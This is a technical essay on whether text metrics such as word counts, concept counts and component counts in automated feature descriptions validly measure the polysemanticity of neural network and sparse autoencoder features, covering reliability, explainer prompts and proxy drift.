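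Text metrics for features could suffer from both noise and bias. If a program counts concepts by counting the word "and", the phrase "research and development" adds an extra concept to an occasional description, which is mostly noise. Bias would arise if explainers tended to describe features for computer code by listing symbols, such as "brackets, semicolons and indentation", even when the feature follows one pattern. As with the mining company, the usual wording for the subject would distort the score, and a layer with many code features would look more polysemantic than it is.

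Other word lists have the same problem as the Harvard list. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) estimated that a commercial program called Diction probably misclassified about 83% of the words it counted as optimistic and 70% of those it counted as pessimistic in a large sample of annual reports. "Not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic count. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the negative words in Loughran and McDonald's own list have become less negative over time in annual reports, an example of proxy drift.

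Loughran and McDonald also anticipated that managers who knew about the list could avoid its words, improving the count without any change in the news. They made the list long partly to make this harder. A developer who wants to advertise a monosemantic dictionary could get a better count even more easily, by telling the explainer to write shorter descriptions.

### Language models as measuring instruments

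Social scientists now often ask a language model to score texts. Desai and colleagues searched eight leading journals for papers that did this, covering 2022 to September 2025, and found 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers. For 29 of the tasks, the prompt gave only a word or short phrase for the concept. In one, the researchers asked the model whether a post was "offensive" without defining the word. For just over three quarters of the 50 tasks, researchers compared the model's scores with some reference, usually human labels, which is convergent evidence. They reported no validation for eight tasks and only one type for another 28.

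The numbers are small and come from the first years of a new practice. Desai and colleagues also left out most papers that measure properties of language models themselves, so the figures don't describe interpretability research. But they show that a paper can get into a top journal with its main measurement barely checked. One comparison used labels for 50 of 68,000 posts, too few to reveal much about rare categories.

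Even close agreement with human labels can mislead, because a model may reach the right label through a surface cue that happens to accompany the concept (Pita 2026, *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*). In one of Pita's examples, four language models labeled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen labels, the errors depended on who was speaking. Errors on low educational ambition were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts and 49% more positive for parents of sons than for parents of daughters, enough to create a pattern that wasn't in the interviews. A conventional classifier trained on the same labels had biased errors for only one of the nineteen, which suggests that the difficulty of the task did not cause the bias.

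Pita concludes that agreement between a model and human coders shows reliability but does not establish validity. This seems to conflict with Campbell and Fiske, who treat agreement between different methods as evidence of validity. Which view applies depends on whether people and language models are independent methods. In one study that Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts whether speed daters were attracted to each other. Their judgments correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. An explainer and a human reader can likewise agree and be wrong if both take a list of nouns as a sign of several meanings.

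As a remedy, Pita proposes breaking a concept into yes-or-no questions, requiring a quotation from the text for each answer, and combining the answers by an explicit rule. For polysemanticity, the questions might be whether the activating passages fall into at least two groups and whether a single concept covers them all. A feature would count as polysemantic if the first answer were yes and the second no. A researcher could then see whether an error came from missing a group or from overlooking a shared concept such as "vertical rails". The method has to be applied to the passages themselves, because a description may have left out one of the groups. Pita leaves the full demonstration of the method to a later paper.

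Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a rarer kind of evidence, texts and survey answers about concerns from the same 348 participants in a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. A model from the Qwen family scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. The scores from five runs agreed almost perfectly, at above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but their correlations with the survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

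The correlations were low partly because the prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the person was. Nearly everyone who raised safety in a submission expressed concern, so the model's scores bunched at the top. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, and the low correlations don't prove that the model misread the texts, but they do mean that the text scores can't substitute for the survey answers. Similarly, the number of concepts a description mentions is different from the number a feature responds to, and an explainer that always wrote the same description would not bring the two any closer.

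The results also show a failure of invariance. On a standardized scale, business associations scored 1.0 higher on average in their texts than in their survey answers, and public authorities scored 0.7 lower. If those gaps held at every level, an authority would score 1.7 higher in the survey than an association with the same text score. With only 38 associations and 15 authorities, the exact gaps are uncertain, but ranking the two groups by their texts would poorly predict how they rank in the survey.

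### Where the analogy strains

In all these studies, the subjects, whether people or companies, wrote the text, whereas in automated interpretability the explainer writes it, and the explainer is part of the measuring instrument. Loughran and McDonald could fix a bad word list and recount, because the filings still contained everything the companies had written. If an explainer is given passages about Los Angeles and Socrates and mentions only Los Angeles, a better counting method can't recover the omission, so the researcher has to go back to the activations.

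Cronbach and Meehl discuss a precedent from psychology, tests of "empathy" in which a judge briefly observed a person and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they could not be evidence of insight into particular individuals. An explainer can have general tendencies too. If it adds two examples to every description, all the counts rise by the same amount and comparisons between features still hold, but if it adds examples only for subjects it knows well, the comparisons change.

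Independent methods are also harder to find. The explainer, the model that scores its descriptions and the model that turns them into vectors may all have learned from similar text. Using a different company's model for each step makes the methods less alike, but probably not as different as Campbell and Fiske had in mind. Direct tests on activations and human readings of passages are more likely to be independent.

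In other respects interpretability researchers have an easier job. They don't have to allow for subjects who choose their words to impress regulators or investors. They can run a model on any text they like, as often as they like, and can switch a feature off to see what changes. They can also train small models on data whose concepts they chose themselves. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than one after uncontrolled events, but such experiments on people are often slow, costly or unethical. A researcher who suspects that a language model's feature also responds to Socrates can test this by writing a sentence about him and looking at the activation.

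## How passages, prompts and explainer models shape the description

The measuring instrument includes the explainer model, the passages it reads and the instructions it follows. Researchers choose all three, and each choice can change the wording of a description while the feature stays the same. Most experiments measure how these choices affect accuracy scores but not how they affect the wording, so the evidence is uneven. Sample descriptions in the papers fill some of the gap.

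### The corpus

In the BERT experiment from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), one coordinate, neuron 221, got three incompatible descriptions. Its top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a walkie-talkie or a business card. Across the experiment's four corpora, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

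That figure is not a reliable measure of polysemanticity, because random directions in BERT produced patterns just as often. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Sentences from each corpus occupy their own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The top sentences in almost any direction are therefore similar, because they lie near one another at the edge of a region. So the number of patterns depends partly on the number of corpora.

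Descriptions of SAE features can change with the corpus too. Van der Ben and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash describe the same features using text from each of four corpora: the Pile (a broad mix of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. Gemini Flash described one feature of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, as titles and headings on the Pile, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly-language source code on GitHub. It described a feature of Pythia-160M as bacteria and infection on the Pile and as computer viruses on GitHub. "Infection" covers both descriptions of the Pythia feature, but it is hard to think of anything that covers all three descriptions of the Apertus feature.

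The corpus also determines which features get a description. When Paulo and colleagues switched from their web text to the Pile, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 1%. The average number of concepts per description would therefore cover a different set of features on each corpus.

### Which passages, and how many

When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described "The concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. When given passages from the whole range of activations, it described words for separation and also "buff, buffs, or Buffy". A reader would count one concept in the first description and at least two in the second. The second was also more accurate, with a detection score of 0.93 compared with 0.74 for the first.

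Wider sampling had the opposite effect on another feature. The explainer described food, often leftovers, when it was given the strongest passages. When it was given the wider sample, it wrote vaguely about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54. So a longer list from a wider sample may mean that the explainer has found a second meaning, or that it has missed the first. These changes in individual features are barely visible in the median detection score, which was 0.72 with the strongest passages and 0.74 with passages from every band of activation strength.

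The number of passages also has little effect on the accuracy scores. The median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 passages to 0.74 with 40, and did not rise further with 60. But using too few passages can make the concept count wrong while barely lowering the accuracy score. For the invented feature that activates on Los Angeles and Socrates, a random sample would miss Socrates 35% of the time with 10 passages, 12% with 20 and 1.5% with 40.

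Changing the length of the passages had little effect on the scores either, although 32 tokens can't reveal a feature that tracks something over several pages. Where the passage stops may matter more. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each passage ends at the activating token, after up to 32 earlier tokens, so the explainer isn't given the text that follows. This makes it harder to describe features that are best understood by their effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads the model to produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. They describe such features by showing the explainer which next tokens become more likely when they strengthen the feature. The resulting description lists the feature's effects, so counting the concepts in it does not measure how varied the feature's inputs are.

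Removing the list of activation strengths from the prompt lowered median detection by only 0.01. That comparison doesn't measure the effect of the delimiters around activating tokens, which could matter a good deal for a feature that activates on "court" in sports reports. An explainer might well write "tennis" if nothing were marked, but marking only that word could lead it to write "the word 'court'" instead.

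### Instructions and sample descriptions

Van der Ben and colleagues prompted the explainer to "Focus on the common pattern across all examples" and to answer in one or two sentences. A polysemantic feature has no such pattern. An explainer that follows the prompt can name a category broad enough to cover everything, describe only the larger group of passages, or say that the pattern is unclear, which the prompt allows. None of these answers lists the two meanings that a concept count is supposed to find.

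The same prompt contains two sample descriptions, "Mathematical equations and formulas" and "Python source code and programming constructs", each of which joins two closely related things with "and". Many of the resulting descriptions also list related things, such as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" and "Headings, titles, or introductory sections". A program that counts listed items would find three in each of these, though most readers would see one subject. Nobody has shown that the samples caused this pattern, but a researcher could easily test this by replacing them with samples that each name one thing.

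The prompt from Paulo and colleagues steers descriptions in the opposite direction. It forbids lists of interpretations and discourages examples of important tokens, and one of its worked examples ends with "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The two prompts could easily give different concept counts for the same feature.

Length limits directly affect descriptions. van der Ben and colleagues tried a ten-word limit because one of their explainers, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, tended to write more than Gemini Flash. The limit lowered simulation scores on Apertus and hardly changed them on Pythia. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* prompts its explainer for one sentence, caps the output at 120 tokens, and has the explainer always pick the most probable next token. Running it again on the same prompt should therefore give the same description, but that doesn't show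 whether ten slightly different passages would have produced the same text.

### The explainer and newer kinds of evidence

Several explainers get similar scores. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score was 0.75 for descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.74 for those by Llama 3.1 70B and 0.74 for those by people. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.70. Descriptions with similar scores can still differ from one another and contain errors. *DECODE* (2026), which diagnoses failures in automated interpretation, calls explainers "prone to generating unfaithful explanations". The models in the comparison date from 2024. A current model would probably miss fewer of the patterns in its passages and might follow an instruction against lists more faithfully, but it still couldn't report a meaning that the passages lack.

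Some 2026 methods replace the passages with another kind of evidence. A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation vector in English, then tries to rebuild the vector from that description. A researcher can collect these descriptions for the tokens where a feature is strongest and give them to the explainer. This was tried informally on 40 features. For one feature, the label written from passages was about the word "Redbubble", the name of a print-on-demand site, while the label written from decoded descriptions was about e-commerce selling guides. Some of the feature's weaker activations fitted neither label, including one in an article about a bandit. On average, both kinds of label scored close to chance, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either.

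Decoded texts can also mislead the explainer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for several Claude models, where 1 is perfect. But this score compares vectors and does not check whether the decoded text is true. If the text mentions something false that happens to help the reconstruction, the explainer may list it as one of the feature's concepts.

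Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, label features without using any passages of text. They add a feature's direction to the internal activations of a Gemma 3 model and train the model to write the feature's label. For one feature, the public label was "Gu followed by letters or syllables" and theirs was "gu- prefix". According to a judge model, labels from the best setup agreed with the public ones for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set.

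Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once, a rare test of how an explainer handles a known mixture. A feature for love and enthusiasm plus one for coffee produced "love of coffee", and one for rivers plus one for overflowing produced "river overflow". An equal mixture of two orthogonal concepts has a polysemanticity of 0.5 by the geometric measure, but each of these labels names a single idea. We can't infer how often this happens, because Meng and colleagues selected the examples. There is reason to expect it, though, because a judge model had kept only training features whose passages shared a coherent pattern, so the explainer had few chances to learn how to label two unrelated meanings.

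### How far the scores can be repeated

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices affect accuracy scores. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features in each experiment, and varied one thing at a time:

- the corpus (the four described above);
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they took at random from a feature's 100 strongest, with five draws;
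- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the phrasing, using the original description and three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash scored every description by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high when the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that clearly express its description.

Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of reliability:

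ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance measures stable differences between features, and the second measures how much one feature's scores vary across conditions. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues count that as good and anything below 0.50 as poor. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
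| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Phrasing | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Simulation scores on Pythia agreed well before and after a paraphrase (0.860) but hardly at all between corpora (0.028). Some of the disagreement between corpora may be real, since Wikipedia contains little that a code feature would respond to. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the top ten on another no more than expected by chance.

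A true ratio of variances can't be negative, but an estimate can be when scores differ as much between draws of one feature as between features. The negative values here probably arose because something that all features in a draw had in common, perhaps a random seed, shifted their scores together. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and the five draws came in the same order on Apertus. If the random choices had been separate for each feature, their effects should have averaged out over so many features. Removing the shared shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12, by a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations. That is still poor, but the original result may be weaker evidence about the effect of random selection than it seems.

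To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues fitted a model in which each source adds its own random amount to a score. The share of source *f* is

share of *f* = σ²_f / (sum of the variances of all sources)

For simulation on Pythia, the paper's appendix attributes 50% to the draw (59% in the main text), 38% to the corpus, 5% to the explainer, 4% to the phrasing and 2% to the type of SAE. For detection on Pythia, the corpus has the largest share, 60%. The type of SAE has its largest share, 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus has 46%. In each case the five shares add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features. The percentages therefore compare the sources only with one another. They support the paper's warning that a small difference in score between two types of SAE may come from the pipeline, but they don't measure how much of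 a feature's score is noise.

### What this means for text metrics

The study also found that scores varied while descriptions stayed similar. For one Pythia feature, two draws gave the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.73 and −0.01. Because the descriptions are identical, the difference probably comes from the test passages. All five descriptions of this feature list two or three things, so its concept count would have been fairly steady even though its score varied widely.

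The claim that descriptions stay similar is weaker for changes of corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues turned descriptions into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. On Pythia, the average was 0.94 between paraphrases, 0.89 between draws, 0.85 between explainers and 0.84 between corpora. An average of 0.84 is compatible with large changes in content. The descriptions of the Apertus feature as headings, passive constructions and assembly code have nothing obvious in common, yet their average similarity was 0.81.

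The ICCs in the table measure the reliability of scores, not of text metrics. A text metric could be more reliable than the scores, because it doesn't depend on test passages, or less reliable, because it depends on wording. For example, replacing "plural nouns" with "nouns that refer to more than one thing" adds six words to a description, but simulation scores barely change under paraphrasing. A high ICC for simulation scores across paraphrases is therefore no evidence that word counts are stable.

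Researchers can measure the reliability of a text metric by describing each feature several times, each time from a fresh draw, and computing the intraclass correlation of the counts. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend this check for scores, and also recommend reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. For text metrics, the full prompt also belongs on that list, including any sample descriptions and length limit.

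Low reliability weakens correlations with other measures. The standard formula for this, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose the true correlation between concept counts and people's ratings of polysemanticity is 0.70, and the counts have a reliability of 0.50 and the ratings 0.80. The observed correlation will be 0.70 × √(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.44. Reliability can also differ between groups of features. If the counts had a reliability of 0.80 in early layers and 0.30 in late ones, the observed correlations would be 0.56 and 0.34. A researcher might conclude that the metric is less valid in late layers, when only its reliability has changed.

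The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but the result depends on which reliability is used. For simulation scores on Pythia, using the ICC across paraphrases would raise an observed correlation by 8%, while using the ICC across corpora would multiply it by six. A researcher who wants to generalize to other corpora needs the ICC across corpora, but a correction that large is mostly a sign that the data are too unreliable to estimate the true correlation.

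The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is false for two text metrics computed from the same descriptions. If an explainer's description of one feature rambles, its word count and concept count both rise, so the correlation between them can be too high instead of too low. Low reliability affects averages less than it affects claims about single features. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 concept shrink to about 0.03 in an average over 1,000 features, but averaging doesn't reduce an error that the prompt adds to every description.

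### Proxy drift

A perfectly repeatable metric can still come to measure something different over time. This change in the relation between a stand-in measure and what it is meant to measure is called proxy drift, and it can happen to text metrics in at least three ways.

A new explainer can change the concept count even when the features stay the same. This matters because researchers often compare a new dictionary with published labels for an old one, and a different model may have written each set. Two explainers can have similar average scores and still do well on partly different features. On Pythia, descriptions by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini had average simulation scores of 0.740 and 0.753, but the intraclass correlation between their scores was only 0.568. The safest remedy is to have the new explainer describe the old dictionary again. Any change in the old dictionary's concept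 count then comes from the explainer.

Drift can also come from a new kind of feature, and text analysis has a well-documented precedent. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a large collection into "topics", which are lists of words that tend to occur together. Researchers wanted topics that make sense to people, but human ratings are slow, so they adopted an automatic measure of coherence. For two words *a* and *b*, it is

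NPMI = log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a,b)

P(a,b) is the probability that both words occur within a short stretch of text. If each word has a probability of 0.01 and the pair has a probability of 0.001, the NPMI is 0.33. NPMI is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that occur only together, however rare they are. A 2014 study found that NPMI correlated with human judgments of classical topic models. Researchers then used it to show that newer neural topic models were better.

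Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models and found that none had used human evaluations of coherence. They then compared one classical model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. People rated topics on a three-point scale and tried to spot a word that didn't belong. One neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automated measure of coherence. People were somewhat better at spotting the intruder word in that model's topics but gave higher ratings to the classical model's. In simulated comparisons between sets of 50 topics, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI corresponded to no meaningful difference in human scores.

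The likely reason is that the winning model produced narrower topics. One topic, "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", scored 0.456, while a classical topic about railways scored 0.274. People said they knew the words in about 70% of cases for the winning model and in over 90% for the others. Excluding people who didn't know the words raised the winning model's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

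Text metrics carry a similar risk when researchers move from neurons to SAE features, or from small dictionaries to large ones. Paulo and colleagues compared two Gemma dictionaries on the same sample of web text. In the larger one, 30% of features activated no more than 200 times, against about 10% in the smaller one. They suggest that the larger dictionary has learned more features specific to particular data. If describing such features takes technical terms and extra conditions, a metric checked on the smaller dictionary could be higher on the larger one even if the features are no more polysemantic.

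The third cause is optimization. Hoyle and colleagues ask whether Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," applies to topic models. Some neural models use word vectors that contain much the same co-occurrence statistics as NPMI, so they can score well on NPMI without producing topics that help a reader understand the collection.

Researchers are now starting to optimize explainers too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) first trains an explainer on public labels, then uses activations to train it to prefer some descriptions over others. One of its tests measures whether another model, given only the description, can write text that activates the feature. Suppose a training signal rewarded the average activation on such text, and our invented feature activated at strength 8 on Los Angeles and 2 on Socrates. The description "Los Angeles" would score 8, while "Los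 Angeles or Socrates" would score 5 if the writing model split its texts evenly between the two. Training would favor the first description, so the concept count would fall from two to one even though the feature hadn't changed and no one was trying to lower the count. *SAEExplainer* doesn't report this effect, and its other tests, which compare strongly and weakly activating passages, might expose it.

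Explainers may also come to be trained for brevity. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter descriptions generally more useful and plan to take length into account in future scores. An explainer trained on such a score would be rewarded for omitting a rare second meaning whenever the extra words would lower the score more than the added accuracy would raise it.

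## Word counts, concept counts and description length

The number of words in a description is the easiest text metric to compute. The argument for using it is that more polysemantic features should have longer descriptions. For example, a feature that responds to tennis and to tax law takes two phrases to describe, while one that responds only to tennis takes one. OpenAI relied on the same idea when it warned that a highly polysemantic neuron may have no short description.

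This conclusion follows only if naming another unrelated meaning takes more words and the explainer notices and names each meaning. Anything else that lengthens descriptions also must not differ much between the features, or groups of features, that a researcher compares.

### Qualifiers take words too

"Plural nouns in scientific and technical writing" has seven words and one concept, while "Tennis or tax law" has four words and two unrelated concepts. Ranking these descriptions by length gives the opposite order to ranking them by number of concepts.

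A hypothetical model gives an idea of how much damage this can do. Suppose that the number of words in a description is

length = 2 + 4 × concepts + 3 × qualifiers

where a qualifier is a condition such as "in scientific writing". In this model every extra concept adds four words, so extra meanings really do take extra words. But a description of one concept with three qualifiers has 15 words, and a description of two concepts without qualifiers has only 10.

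Suppose also that 20% of features have two concepts and the rest have one, and that every feature is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three qualifiers. The correlation between length and number of concepts is then 0.43. Length would still be a poor way to pick out polysemantic features, though many researchers would be content with that correlation. Of the features whose descriptions have at least 13 words, 57% have only one concept, because one-concept features are four times as common overall.

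Averaging over a whole layer cancels out random differences in qualifiers, but not systematic ones. If 30% of features have two concepts instead of 20%, the average description grows by only 0.4 words. An average of 0.2 more qualifiers per feature adds 0.6 words, so a layer with fewer polysemantic features could easily have longer descriptions.

### What explainers add and leave out

Real explainers differ in wordiness by much more than half a word. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini describe the same SAE features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 in three ways. They used two common natural-language prompts and a third that asked for a structured language of their own, loosely modeled on regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use. The median description was 139 characters long with one natural-language prompt, 55 with the other and 41 in the structured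 language.

The middle half of the descriptions ran from 119 to 166 characters with the wordier prompt and from 46 to 66 with the other. The wordier prompt also gave the explainer 20 passages instead of 5, and the additional passages may have revealed more meanings. But the structured descriptions drew on 10 passages, were the shortest of all, and did about as well as natural language on tests of accuracy, so most of the extra length must have been padding. For one feature, the structured description was just the string "54", while the natural-language description used 17 words to connect that sequence with years, times, numeric references and events.

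An explainer probably pads some descriptions more than others, which distorts comparisons between features. When it can't find a pattern, it may hedge with a phrase like "various terms, possibly related to formal or technical contexts", which adds words mainly to the descriptions of features that are hard to interpret. Extra words can also be wrong. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would or wouldn't activate a feature, given its description. One feature activated on variants of "expected to", but its description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. Relying on that addition, one participant wrote a sentence about the meaning of the phrase that they thought wouldn't activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

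Length limits have the opposite effect. A ten-word limit would cut the 15-word description in the model to the length of a description of two bare concepts. An explainer told to be brief might also drop every qualifier whenever it has two concepts to name. Descriptions of two concepts would then always have 10 words, while descriptions of one concept would still average 10.5, so longer descriptions would be weak evidence of *less* polysemanticity.

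EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, experimented with a prompt that has the explainer reason in steps before it writes its answer. The explainer first lists up to five interesting tokens from the passages. If a feature responds to six unrelated words, the list that the later steps build on omits at least one of them.

Umbrella terms also hide meanings. An explainer might describe the invented feature for Los Angeles and Socrates in two words, as "proper nouns". When Meng and colleagues chose labels for training their explainer, they told a judge model to be conservative about vague words such as "things" and "terms", and about broad comma-separated lists. The judge could accept a list only if its items described "one unified local property". The rule is sensible, but applying it requires judging what the items have in common, which a program that counts words or commas doesn't do.

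### Descriptions assembled by a search

A search program assembles a description from a fixed list of concepts and keeps the combination that best fits the feature's activations. Writing style doesn't affect the length of these descriptions, so if length tracks polysemanticity for any kind of description, it should do so for these.

Mu and Andreas built their logical formulas by adding one concept at a time, up to a maximum they set. With a maximum of one concept, the unit that detects sports fields got the label "bullring", with an overlap score of 0.05. The score rose to 0.12 with a maximum of three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The unit's description could therefore have one term or ten, depending on the maximum.

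There is also no obvious maximum length for a formula. Across all units in the image classifier, the mean overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten, and improved little after that. In the model that compares sentences, it was still rising past 30 terms. Mu and Andreas used length-10 formulas for every unit when they judged by hand which units were polysemantic, so formula length couldn't have helped to distinguish those units from the rest.

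Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, let the length vary. They describe a neuron in an image classifier as a weighted sum of concepts and predict its activation on an image *x* as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c₁ | x) is the estimated probability that the first concept is in image x, and w₁ is that concept's weight. A program adds a concept only if doing so raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02, and it stops at ten concepts. Oikarinen and Weng prefer this to a fixed length because it can give "longer descriptions to more complex neurons" and simple ones to monosemantic neurons.

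The threshold of 0.02 strongly affects how many concepts a description contains. For a neuron that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, "snow" alone might give a correlation of 0.30, and adding "dog" might raise it to 0.315. Because this gain is less than 0.02, the description would have one concept. With a threshold of 0.01, it would have two. Oikarinen and Weng say that researchers can adjust the threshold to make description lengths more similar across models.

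The table gives their results for the second-to-last layer of five image classifiers. In one version of the method, the concepts come from the dataset's labels. In the other, they come from a wider vocabulary, and an image-and-text model judges which concepts are present. The correlations are between predicted and actual activations on new images.

| Classifier | Concepts (dataset labels) | Correlation | Concepts (wider vocabulary) | Correlation |
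| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 7.60 | 0.43 | 6.08 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.70 | 0.34 | 4.25 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.37 | 0.29 | 4.68 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.97 | 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.53 | 0.19 | 1.51 | 0.22 |

The classifier with the shortest descriptions, ViT-L/32, also has the least accurate ones. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the neurons they studied in the two ViT models tend to be either very uninterpretable or rather monosemantic, and both kinds get short descriptions. For a monosemantic neuron, the first concept provides nearly all of the predictive power, and a second adds too little to be included. For an uninterpretable neuron, hardly any concept on the list improves the correlation by 0.02. Neurons in between get long descriptions because several concepts each predict part of their activations. A short description is therefore a sign of monosemanticity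 only if it is also accurate.

Oikarinen and Weng take the long descriptions for VGG-16 as a sign that its neurons are polysemantic. Some probably are. One neuron's description combines trees, large outdoor scenes, rays, porcupines, elephants and aquatic mammals, which would be hard to cover with one concept. But the count of six means little, since rays and aquatic mammals may both be there because of water. With the wider vocabulary, the same neuron's description has four concepts, "sea", "trees", "porcupine" and "elephant".

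VGG-16's dataset has labels for only 100 kinds of object and 20 broader groups. If a neuron detects something outside that list, the program has to approximate it with several labels, as Mu and Andreas's program did with vertical rails. The limited vocabulary can't fully explain VGG-16's long descriptions, though, because they are still the longest when the program uses the wider vocabulary.

The results for different layers are a better reason for caution, because at least some of the trend in length comes from how well the method suits each layer. In ResNet-50, the average number of concepts from the dataset labels rises from 1.98 in the first of four stages to 4.37 in the last. If length measured polysemanticity, this would mean that polysemanticity more than doubles. But the correlation also rises, from 0.10 to 0.29, and Oikarinen and Weng attribute the low early scores partly to their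 method ignoring where in an image a neuron activates. With the wider vocabulary, the number of concepts rises only from 3.32 to 4.68.

They also tried giving every neuron in the last stage exactly five concepts. With the dataset labels, the average correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.29 for variable lengths. With the wider vocabulary, it was 0.38 in both cases. So descriptions can be just as accurate when their length carries no information about the neuron.

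A direct test of the argument would compare the length of each description with an independent count of the feature's unrelated meanings. Mu and Andreas had human judgments of polysemanticity, but their formulas were all the same length. The lengths varied in Oikarinen and Weng's work, which had no independent judgments. Their results are a reason not to treat length as a measure of polysemanticity without further evidence, but they don't show how strongly the two would correlate for a good explainer's descriptions of SAE features.

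### Counting components

Counting concepts instead of words keeps most of the padding out of the count. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) go further in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* by changing the format of the description. They argue that automated explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Their explainer replaces the sentence with a structured description made of components, which it refines through a branching series of revisions. They also analyze how feature complexity and polysemanticity change across a model's layers.

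A plain count of components doesn't separate complexity from polysemanticity, because it counts an extra condition on one concept the same as an extra concept. In the structured language of Boggust and colleagues, the basic components are exact strings, variants of a word, and categories of meaning, and a context can restrict any of them. Their description of a feature for "left" in political contexts, followed by "right", has three components, while their description of a feature for clothing and for the name Ernest has two. The first feature gets the higher count even though only the second covers unrelated concepts, which is the same fault the word count has in the worked example.

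Boggust and colleagues measure complexity by the number of components, which is easier to defend. They examined 1,000 features per layer in each of three dictionaries and found that the average number of components rises across layers. Descriptions with a single basic component become less common, while sequences ("this, then that") and alternatives ("this or that") become more common. Only the rise in alternatives could be evidence of more polysemanticity, and whether it is depends on what the alternatives are.

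An obvious improvement is to count only the alternatives. The table gives all three counts for short descriptions of features mentioned so far, both real and invented. It also includes an example that Boggust and colleagues use to illustrate inconsistent wording, a feature for "fruit" whose description sometimes lists the capitalized form separately.

| Description | Words | Components | Alternatives | Unrelated concepts |
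| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural nouns in scientific and technical writing | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tennis or tax law | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The political word "left" followed by "right" | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clothing or Ernest | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "fruit" or "Fruit" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cradle, autobus or fire escape (vertical rails) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Proper nouns (Los Angeles and Socrates) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

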